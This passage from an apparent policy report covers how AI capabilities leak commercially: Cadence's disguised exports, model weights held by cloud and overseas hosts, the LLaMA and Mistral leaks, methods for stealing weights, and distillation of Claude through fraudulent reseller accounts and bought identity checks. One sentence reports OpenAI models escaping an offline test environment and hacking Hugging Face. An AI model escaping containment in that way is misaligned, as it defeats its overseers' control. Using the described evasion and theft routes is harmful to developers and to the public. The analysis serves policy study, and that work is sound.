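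Cadence's records had called the customer Central South CAD Center, or CSCC, since at least 2002. They listed its address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, and the university's campus there included a 54 Deya Road. In May 2015 Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 the account manager told a professor at the university that future projects could continue under the CSCC name or any other. In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email about customers and resend it without its mention of the People's Liberation Army.

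The sales staff almost certainly understood the rules. One of them said in a March 2016 presentation that the US had "embargoed" the university, and Cadence had trained them to report any customer directly involved with the Chinese military. Cadence's technicians installed hardware on the campus and knew that it was a military site with strict rules on remote support. Staff emailed licence keys to professors at their university addresses, and two sales managers received weekly reports on technical support for the university.

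These support records eventually exposed the arrangement. In 2020 a change in the export rules led Cadence's compliance staff to review its Chinese customers. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but they saw that its contacts used university email addresses and that Cadence's equipment was on the campus. Cadence closed the account that September. It had only one export control officer until the end of 2019, which looks like the underspending that Gordon and Loeb's model predicts.

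The plea agreement lists 56 unlawful exports worth $45.3m: ten sales of hardware, 17 of software and seven of design technology, and 22 loans of hardware. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* gives the number as 59. Commission only partly explains the exports. Almost half of the account manager's pay in 2020 may have come from commission on CSCC, but for the three managers above, the share was between 0.5% and 1.4%. They may have cared more about their sales targets or about keeping an old customer, though the court papers don't explain their motives.

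After Cadence closed CSCC's account, the head of CSCC complained to a senior Cadence executive that other American companies were still selling to CSCC, and wrote that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. The executive forwarded the complaint to other executives, remarking that Cadence's competitors were still doing business with CSCC. Within weeks Cadence agreed to let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium. Cadence checked that Phytium was a separate legal company and obtained a signed promise that nobody on the Entity List would use the products in violation of US law. But it already knew that its earlier sales had gone to the university, and one employee wrote to a colleague that CSCC and Phytium were "the same customer". Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium at the end of March 2021, the month after the Commerce Department sent it a subpoena. The department put Phytium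 on the Entity List about a week later.

Cadence agreed to pay a criminal fine of $72.5m and to forfeit the $45.3m. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a separate civil penalty of $95m (*Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2025). Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the total came to a little over $140m, about three times the value of the exports. Cadence's agreement with the prosecutors, which needed a judge's approval, also put the company on probation for three years. The prosecutors took 20% off the maximum fine because Cadence had cooperated and improved its compliance, though it had not reported the exports itself. Cadence dismissed one of the sales directors in February 2021, but the account manager stayed until September 2024.

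### One lawful case and one crime

Nvidia and Cadence each helped a customer get more out of their products so they could keep selling to it, and any harm from that help would fall mostly on other people. The cases differ legally in what each company knew about its customer. Nvidia knew who DeepSeek was, and in 2024 it had no public reason to think DeepSeek was anything but a civilian firm. Cadence's sales staff knew their customer was on the Entity List and disguised its name.

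Prosecutors could act against Cadence because the Entity List existed and emails showed that staff had evaded it. To stop Nvidia's help in advance, someone would have had to identify DeepSeek as a risk before its models made it famous. The court papers also give the number of Cadence's exports and their value to the cent. Nobody has put a figure on Nvidia's help, which the company seems to have given as ordinary customer support and may never have invoiced.

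## Model weights placed with partners, cloud providers and customers

Nvidia and Cadence passed on know-how and tooling with the products they sold. A developer that sells access to a large model can keep its methods secret, but it has to put the weights on every machine that runs the model, many of which belong to other companies.

A server with eight high-end chips can hold roughly one copy of a model with a trillion weights. Each server can handle only a limited number of users at once, so a service that needs a thousand servers at busy times keeps about a thousand copies in memory, plus the stored files the servers load them from. Jain and colleagues contrast this with training, when the weights keep changing and stay within a few closely managed clusters. A finished model sits unchanged on rented chips for long periods, so an intruder who gets only part of it at first can come back for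 the rest.

A thousand copies of a model's weights in one well-run building may be little riskier than a single copy, because the same people guard them all. The risk grows mainly when a copy goes to a new holder with its own staff, suppliers and government. Developers have commercial reasons to add holders. Many businesses prefer to buy through a cloud company they already use, and some must keep their data in a particular country or building, so the seller has to bring the model there. The table shows the usual arrangements.

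| Arrangement | Who holds the file | Who controls the machines and keys | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sold through a cloud company's own service | The cloud company | The cloud company | Contract, and the cloud company's own security |
| Chips the developer rents | The developer, on another firm's hardware | The developer runs the software; the landlord controls the building and hardware | Contract, encryption and isolation from other tenants |
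| Overseas site for a national customer | Whoever operates the site | The operator, within reach of the host government | Contract, and conditions on the export of chips |
| Customer's own premises | The customer | The customer, except for any sealed hardware | Licence terms and the sealed hardware |
| Early-access partner that receives the file | The partner | The partner | Confidentiality terms, sometimes a watermark |

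### Cloud companies as hosts

Anthropic's Claude is the clearest case of one model offered on several clouds. Anthropic advertises it as the only frontier model available on all three largest cloud platforms (Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's). Claude Haiku 5.5 was on all three when it came out in October 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

Developers that sell models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling models, give up much of their control over them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps a separate "deployment account" for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and developers cannot access them. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software for running and training it into the accounts. A model on sale in ten regions probably exists in ten accounts.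 This suits customers, who may not want a developer such as Anthropic to see their prompts. But Anthropic can't inspect the machines that hold its weights, and depends on Amazon to tell it if something goes wrong.

AWS monitors how people use the models. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, for OpenAI's closed models it keeps software-flagged traffic for up to 30 days, and for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. Otherwise it promises "zero operator access" to customers' data. That promise covers prompts and answers, but weights should also be harder to copy from a server that no operator can log in to.

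Anthropic has since started a second service on AWS, in which customers sign in and pay through Amazon but Anthropic runs the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* still recommends Bedrock to customers who need their data to stay in a given region or entirely within Amazon's systems. With the new service alone, Anthropic could reach many of Amazon's customers while running the model itself, but it would lose those with the strictest data rules, who are likely to include valuable customers such as banks, hospitals and government bodies.

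Amazon has strong reasons of its own to guard Claude's weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8bn by late 2024 and the reported value of its stake at $60.6bn by February 2026. Amazon has since invested another $5bn. A leak from Bedrock would damage that investment and might deter other developers from using the service. A large cloud company also has far more security staff than most of the firms that could hold a copy, so placing the weights with one is probably among the safer ways to share them. The two companies' interests still differ in places. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its share filing of competition from the cloud providers' own models and admits that customer identity checks vary between sales channels. Large cloud companies are also attractive targets, and Bengio and colleagues list an infiltration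 of Microsoft's email systems among known breaches.

Developers also rent chips and run their own software on them. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and its partners have announced purpose-built data centres, according to Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*. The developer controls the software but not the cables, the building or the other tenants. Jain and colleagues describe three places from which an attacker could reach the weights. The attacker might control another computer on the same network, control another tenant's chip on the fast links between chips, or have access to the building and plug in a device that records the data passing between a server's processor and its GPU.

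In each case the attacker gets raw bytes with no labels showing which part of the model they belong to. These are often enough to reconstruct the model, because standard software stores the weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt a neural network exactly by recording the traffic to a GPU. These are laboratory results, and a frontier model would be harder to steal because it is spread across many chips and one recording device would capture only part of it. Sealed enclaves on the chips would block some of the attacks, but only if every machine involved has one.

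### Foreign sites and customers' own buildings

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman was then the country's national security adviser, was to build the site, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle were to operate it. OpenAI said the site could serve people up to 2,000 miles away, which would require keeping its models' weights there.

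Under that plan, American companies would control the file and the passwords, while the building, the power supply and many of the workers would come under Emirati law. A contract could let OpenAI shut down the service and wipe the machines, but that would not help if somebody in the building had already copied the file. The Emirati government has a reason to honor the deal, because it wants more American chips and needs American permission to get them. That reason would weaken if the government could buy good chips elsewhere or came to value a copy of a model more than the next shipment of chips.

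Google has gone further and put closed models on customers' own premises. In April 2025 it announced that its Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that customers can install in their own data centres, including ones with no connection to outside networks. This is meant for governments and companies that must keep their data on site. The customer has the hardware and an encrypted copy of the weights, and Google relies on hardware enclaves in Nvidia's chips to stop the customer from reading the weights.

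A machine with no outside connection can't send Google a warning, so most of the technical protection has to be in the chip. Enclaves leave the weights unencrypted in the chip's memory, so someone who could probe the hardware might recover them. Few customers could do this, but a government with a good laboratory might. Gekker and colleagues want new hardware that would protect weights better, partly for highly sensitive national security work, where they consider today's enclaves insufficient. National security agencies also have the strongest reasons of any customer to want a model in their own building.

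One of those reasons is that a supplier can cut off a hosted model. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Fable and Mythos models in what Converge Digest calls a "sudden mandated withdrawal". Customers that relied on hosted access would have had to wait, but a customer with its own copy could in practice have kept using the model. Grogan argues that governments will prefer open-weight models because no vendor can take them away. His paper is more an argument than a study of what governments have bought, but the reasoning is sound and also applies to closed weights on a customer's premises. Because nobody can switch off the buyer's copy, the seller loses its main way of stopping misuse.

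### Leaks by people who had permission

The two best-known losses of model weights both began with a copy that the developer had given out on purpose.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Meta sent the files only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta got some of them taken down, but by then people were already adapting the models to run on laptops.

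Meta never publicly named the person responsible. With so many recipients, it would have been surprising if nobody had leaked the files. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, each with a one in 500 chance of leaking the files, the formula used for the unilateralist's curse would give an 86% chance that at least one of them did. Meta's vetting could have reduced each person's chance of leaking, but it would have had to reduce it a great deal to offset the number of recipients.

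The leak seems to have done Meta little harm. In July 2023 it published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. The leak now looks so much like a deliberate release that Grogan describes Meta as having released LLaMA's weights publicly in February 2023. The leak may also have done outsiders little harm, since the models were weaker than the best closed ones of the time and had no unusual ability to cause damage. But the same approval system would have protected a dangerous model no better.

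The Mistral case is closer to an ordinary sale. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and testers noticed that its answers closely resembled Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had trained starting from Llama 2 to begin work with a few customers quickly. Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy, which was also quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to make the file smaller.

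If a developer watermarks each customer's copy differently, it can tell whose copy leaked. That gives customers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't bring the file back. Mensch didn't demand that the user take the model down, and suggested, apparently as a joke, that the user might credit Mistral. He could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and its base was already public. His account shows the commercial pressure on Mistral, a new company that wanted customers to start work before its better models were ready. Mistral lost control of the file even though it had given it to only a small group of chosen customers.

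Developers can give partners early access without handing over the weights. Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview got access to a running model, so the outsiders who also gained access did not obtain its weights.

### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are compatible with that finding if theft means taking a file without permission, since in both cases somebody with permission had the file first. A count of weights that reached people the developer hadn't chosen would include at least those two leaks. This wider count is more useful for studying commercial leakage, which covers both theft and leaks of this kind.

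No confirmed case of weight theft seems to have become public in 2026 either. The known breaches, such as those involving Mythos, the data supplier Mercor and Mistral's code, concerned access, training methods or software.

In April 2026 a group of senators wrote to Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab to find out whether the firms knew more than they had said. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they asked for answers by 20 May to nine questions, including how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights. They also asked whether the firms could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for telling the government about security threats, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The senators probably asked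 about those policies because they were not confident that firms already reported such threats.

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, sent a more direct request to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the merged SpaceX and xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights illegally, and for details of their defences, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing the weights of one advanced model, and that a theft by a hostile group might endanger all of humanity. The companies and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately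 respond to Reuters.

The senators had written to Amazon and Microsoft, but Khanna didn't. Both companies hold copies of other firms' weights, and a developer that can't see into Amazon's accounts may not know about an attempt to steal the copy there. Contracts may require the cloud companies to report such attempts to the developers, but even if Khanna's five firms answered fully, their answers would cover these attempts only as completely as the cloud companies had reported them.

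Alper writes that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known, while Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed cases. They may differ only in wording, or in whether they count leaks like LLaMA's.

### How much the lack of known thefts means

Both the LLaMA and the Mistral leaks became known because the leakers wanted other people to have the files. Someone who steals weights to use them quietly would avoid attention. A lack of public reports can therefore be good evidence against leaks meant to be seen, but almost no evidence against quiet theft. Suppose, using invented rates, that firms notice one in five thefts by skilled states and half of those become public. The public would then hear of one theft in ten, and after five thefts there would still be a 59% chance that it had heard of none. But if nine in ten leaks by angry employees or boastful hackers become public, a single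 leak would stay hidden only 10% of the time.

Firms can be slow to notice what is happening on their own systems. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline, and OpenAI's staff didn't know for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Developers presumably watch their stored weights more closely than a test environment. The weights are also large, and limits on outgoing data can make a big transfer stand out or make it impractically slow. But a patient thief could copy a terabyte in a month at about 3 megabits per second, which is less than many video streams use.

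A firm that notices a theft has reasons to keep quiet. An announcement would alarm customers and investors, and might reveal to the thief how the firm found out. Investigators may also ask it to say nothing. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, but allow delays for national security. The company itself decides whether an attack is material, and it might not consider a theft material if the danger is mostly to outsiders, especially if it is about to replace the stolen model.

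The lack of known cases also has a more reassuring possible explanation, which is that rivals may not need to steal weights. They can download open-weight models, which Perrigo writes are widely seen as three to six months behind the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. Rivals can also use distillation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies doing so. For a company that only wants a good product, these routes are cheaper and less risky than a break-in.

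They are less satisfactory for an intelligence service that wants the best model for breaking into computers, because it may want a lead of even a few months. Such a service would also be the most skilled at staying hidden, so the record is least informative about thieves of this kind. Firms are also least prepared to stop them. Bengio and colleagues write that some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, that others have made no public commitment, and that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

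## Selling access: resellers and distillation

A company can distill a competitor's model without the weights by buying the model's answers, often through a reseller that hides the company's identity. The competitor may earn money from the sale.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer sends a set of tasks, such as several thousand programming problems, to a stronger model (the teacher) and keeps the good replies. It then fine-tunes its own model (the student) to predict those replies one token at a time. A student that predicts them well will usually handle similar problems much as the teacher does.

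Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University distilled OpenAI's o1 model on a small scale in 2024. They picked about 5,000 of its answers, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes the case. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive question can be used repeatedly.

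The word originally had a narrower meaning. In the method that gave distillation its name, the student learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Given the words "the capital of Australia is", a teacher might put 90% on Canberra and 8% on Sydney, and the student would learn both numbers. Companies that sell access don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so an outsider has to learn from the chosen words alone. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains this in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

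Answers are more useful for distillation if they include the model's reasoning. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a student model trained on it can learn how to work through a problem. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning by default. Google began hiding Gemini's too, and Lambert thinks the likely reason was fear of distillation. A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts or generate new tasks for it to practise on.

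### What Anthropic found

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its reply, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was under 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could reach.

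MiniMax mostly wanted Claude's skills in programming and using other software. Moonshot wanted those too, along with image understanding and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against checklists and write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the replies so it could teach its own models to avoid such subjects.

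Anthropic traced the accounts through their internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic used the request data to trace them to particular researchers. Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans, and Anthropic detected it while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

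Anthropic has described this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check it. But there are several kinds of evidence, and a mistake about all three companies seems unlikely. OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. The congressional witness Yusuf Mahmood quotes the memo as accusing Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities.

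Anthropic published much larger numbers on 10 September, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) report.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
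| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | not named | over 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused of secretly running a reseller |

Anthropic linked about 3,500 accounts to Alibaba. At their peak, the accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, an average of more than 800 each. They all used the same fixed instruction, meant to make Claude write out its reasoning, and Anthropic treated this as proof of a single coordinated effort.

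Anthropic said that some of the traffic came from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, and that the companies had passed these customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own. Moonshot did this with nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. The companies got better answers for their customers and, according to Anthropic, training data.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes some of the data that reached Anthropic's servers. One user, who Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, had asked Moonshot's chatbot whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Traffic from DeepSeek included working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, this commercial traffic also leaked secrets in the other direction, from Chinese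 and Russian officials to an American company.

### The reseller's business

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three developers in the February case reached it through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and when Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

Chinese developers call these businesses "transfer stations". Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, explains that a station runs a server abroad and holds a pool of accounts. Customers send it requests and pay in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps. The station forwards each request to Anthropic as its own and returns the reply, so Anthropic sees only the station.

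Stations often charge between 10% and 30% of the official price. They can do so partly because they get access cheaply, by collecting free trial credit, reselling student and company discounts, and splitting one flat-rate subscription among several people. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, also lists stolen credit cards.

Some resellers also cheat their customers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers and tested three of them closely. Of the 24 services they tested, 11 failed a check that compared their answers with known "fingerprints" of each model. One Google model scored about 84% on a set of medical questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A developer that buys training data this way may therefore be getting the output of a different model from the one it paid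 for.

The third possible source of income is the customers' data. A station can keep every prompt and reply that passes through it, and records of real programming work would make good training material. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling these records, though she could not verify it. Anthropic lends this some support in its September report, where it accuses another Chinese company, SenseTime, of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an Anthropic account.

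The trade is large. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes a tenant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 businesses sold access to American models. The security company Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 relay servers for users in China, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). Seventeen of the relays it examined sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they got back. Team Cymru thought this might be large-scale automated querying, but it could not confirm distillation because it could not read the traffic. The ratio would also fit ordinary programming assistants, which send a model long files and get short edits back. Someone collecting answers to train on would want long answers.

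A ban helps resellers because it removes the official seller but not the demand. Qian lists professors, students, hobbyists and technology company employees among their customers. She writes that the Chinese government has little interest in stopping the resellers, although unregistered AI services are illegal in China.

Russia had almost no unofficial resellers at the end of 2025 and about 50 by August 2026, according to ua.news' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). Demand rose sharply in the autumn, when Anthropic blocked more Russian accounts, but much of the growth came earlier. Price also mattered, since some resellers undercut the official rate by 70%. A Russian firm that sells access legally put the resellers' turnover at 100 to 150 million roubles a month, against about 700 million for legal sellers.

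A ban also makes distillers harder to detect, because a student's homework and a competitor's data collection arrive from the same reseller's server. If Anthropic sold Claude in China, most honest Chinese programmers would have accounts in their own names, and the remaining reseller traffic would look more suspicious. But lifting the ban would also let competitors' corporate affiliates and the Chinese military apply openly, so this drawback is not a decisive argument against it.

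### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In April, the White House took up the developers' complaint and accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take American AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

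The agencies went further than Anthropic had, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. They also said DeepSeek's famous $5.6m training cost was misleading because it left out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got from American models.

The agencies published little evidence for this, and some of their dates are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that they say DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several campaigns. Either way, their more detailed claims call for some caution.

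China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Its spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation similarly at a July meeting with American officials. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

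The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the Americans' complaint, which was about false accounts and hidden identities. The agencies and Anthropic both accept that distillation is legitimate, and Anthropic distills its own models to make cheaper ones. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models.

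The charge of a double standard has some force. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American developer Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. However, Moonshot had published that model's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need to deceive anyone. Critics had a stronger argument in Anthropic's own past. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5bn to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The settlement makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts existed.

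The Chinese government seems to have encouraged distillation only in general terms. Reuters found that government policy documents promote the technique as a way to make AI cheaper for factories but contain no instruction to distill American models. One person told Reuters that developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use ends and organised collection begins, which suggests that the ministry was not directing the work.

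### What it costs to check customers

AI companies want new customers to start using their models within minutes, before they try a competitor's, so they offer free credit and special terms for groups that may spend more later. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts most often came in through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, which meant its marketing budget was in effect subsidising resellers. It has since tightened the checks on those programmes.

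Distillation mostly hurts the seller, so Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to act. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo of their identity document and a live selfie. Qian writes that no other major consumer AI service had gone that far.

Resellers responded by paying other people to pass the checks. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed a woman who earned about a dollar for opening an account and never learned who would use it. In November an Indonesian publication counted 28 offers of help with Claude's identity checks, with prices starting at about $10. At that price, 24,000 verified accounts would cost about $240,000. Bans would raise the total, and one seller warned buyers that Claude might ban an account as soon as it passed. Still, a company that trains large models could afford several times as much, though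 a student could not.

Identity checks also burden honest customers. Some don't want to send a company images of their face and passport, and some don't have a document it will accept. Russian users found in October that their passports did not restore their accounts. Researchers in banned countries often turn to resellers. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that used unofficial services, most of them by authors in places such as China. Some of those papers may describe the behaviour of a model their authors never tested.

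Detection spares most customers the paperwork, but it is sometimes wrong. The agencies suggest looking for accounts that run day and night, subscriptions that hit their limits immediately, and individuals who use as much as a large company. A programmer who leaves several AI agents working overnight might match all three.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and that its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 legitimate ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

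Looking for accounts that behave alike should wrongly flag far fewer honest users, because strangers seldom share a payment card or send the same unusual instruction thousands of times. If it cut the error rate to 0.01%, the provider would wrongly flag only about 1,000 accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless alone but reveals a campaign when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

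A customer wrongly suspected of distillation can at least complain if the provider closes their account. But the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security reports that they also suggest moving suspects to weaker models without telling them. An honest customer would then get worse answers without knowing it, which seems a serious harm when many suspects are likely to be innocent. The agencies' advice to reserve some measures for confirmed cases is easier to justify.

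Anthropic also shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. This helps because a distiller can spread its requests over several companies, none of which sees enough to be sure. But if one company wrongly flags a customer, sharing could lead others to repeat the mistake, so it works best with evidence about groups of accounts.

A developer could prevent most distillation by withdrawing its API and offering the model only inside its own products. Lambert thinks no leading company will risk that, because customers expect an API. Distillation is therefore partly a result of selling to businesses.

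### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering and model design. In the essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the researcher Beren (2026) likewise argues that answers from leading models are a good way to get a new model started at reasoning, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

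At least two companies collected enough data for it to matter. Lambert guessed that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens in the February case. The dataset of example answers used to train Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Lambert expected these to have a negligible effect and suspected that a small team had collected them without most of the company knowing.

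That small figure is now out of date, because DeepSeek's daily average in July was nearly six times its whole February total. But the July traffic came long after V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous. V3 saved computing power mostly through its design, which DeepSeek could not have copied from Claude's answers.

The volume of bought answers is also a poor guide to how much they help. In August, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today* that they help most when a company first trains a model in an unfamiliar field, such as advanced physics problems. Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens what worked. The model has to make those attempts itself, on its owner's chips. Lambert added that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that Claude Fable 5 probably came too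 late to affect Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3, and they may have evidence that Lambert lacks. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to stress distillation. It competes with these companies and supports controls on chip exports to China, and it argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. In June, while preparing to sell shares, it accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges, in a letter seen by Reuters (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Yet the accusation could also hurt the sale, because it raised the question for investors of whether a company can defend its lead if competitors can learn so much by asking its model questions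 (Osmonbekov, 2026). Osmonbekov also notes that existing export controls don't cover distillation. Lambert builds open models and used large amounts of synthetic data for Olmo 3, so he has a stake in the practice remaining acceptable.

The best test came when the supply became harder to get. In November, people familiar with the companies said American safeguards had slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, according to another Reuters story, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One blamed the safeguards for part of the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The accounts are anonymous, and new American limits on overseas computing took effect the same month. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the safeguards would probably have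 an effect first, slowing updates to existing models, while the computing limits would affect the training of new flagships.

The slowdown suggests that distillation saves these companies time, probably months on particular skills, but not that they would stop without it. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 in November, building on an existing model. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. Alibaba, one of those large companies, had by far the highest count, so a company can use distillation heavily without depending on it.

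Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers became harder to collect, one person told Reuters. A distiller needs only one good model whose owner is less strict, so a company that turns customers away to prevent distillation may lose the sales without preventing much distillation.

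## Employees, contractors and job changes

A competitor can use distillation to learn how a model responds, but not how its developers trained it. It can learn that by hiring some of those developers, which is legal and common. Employees also leave to start competitors, as when a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic.

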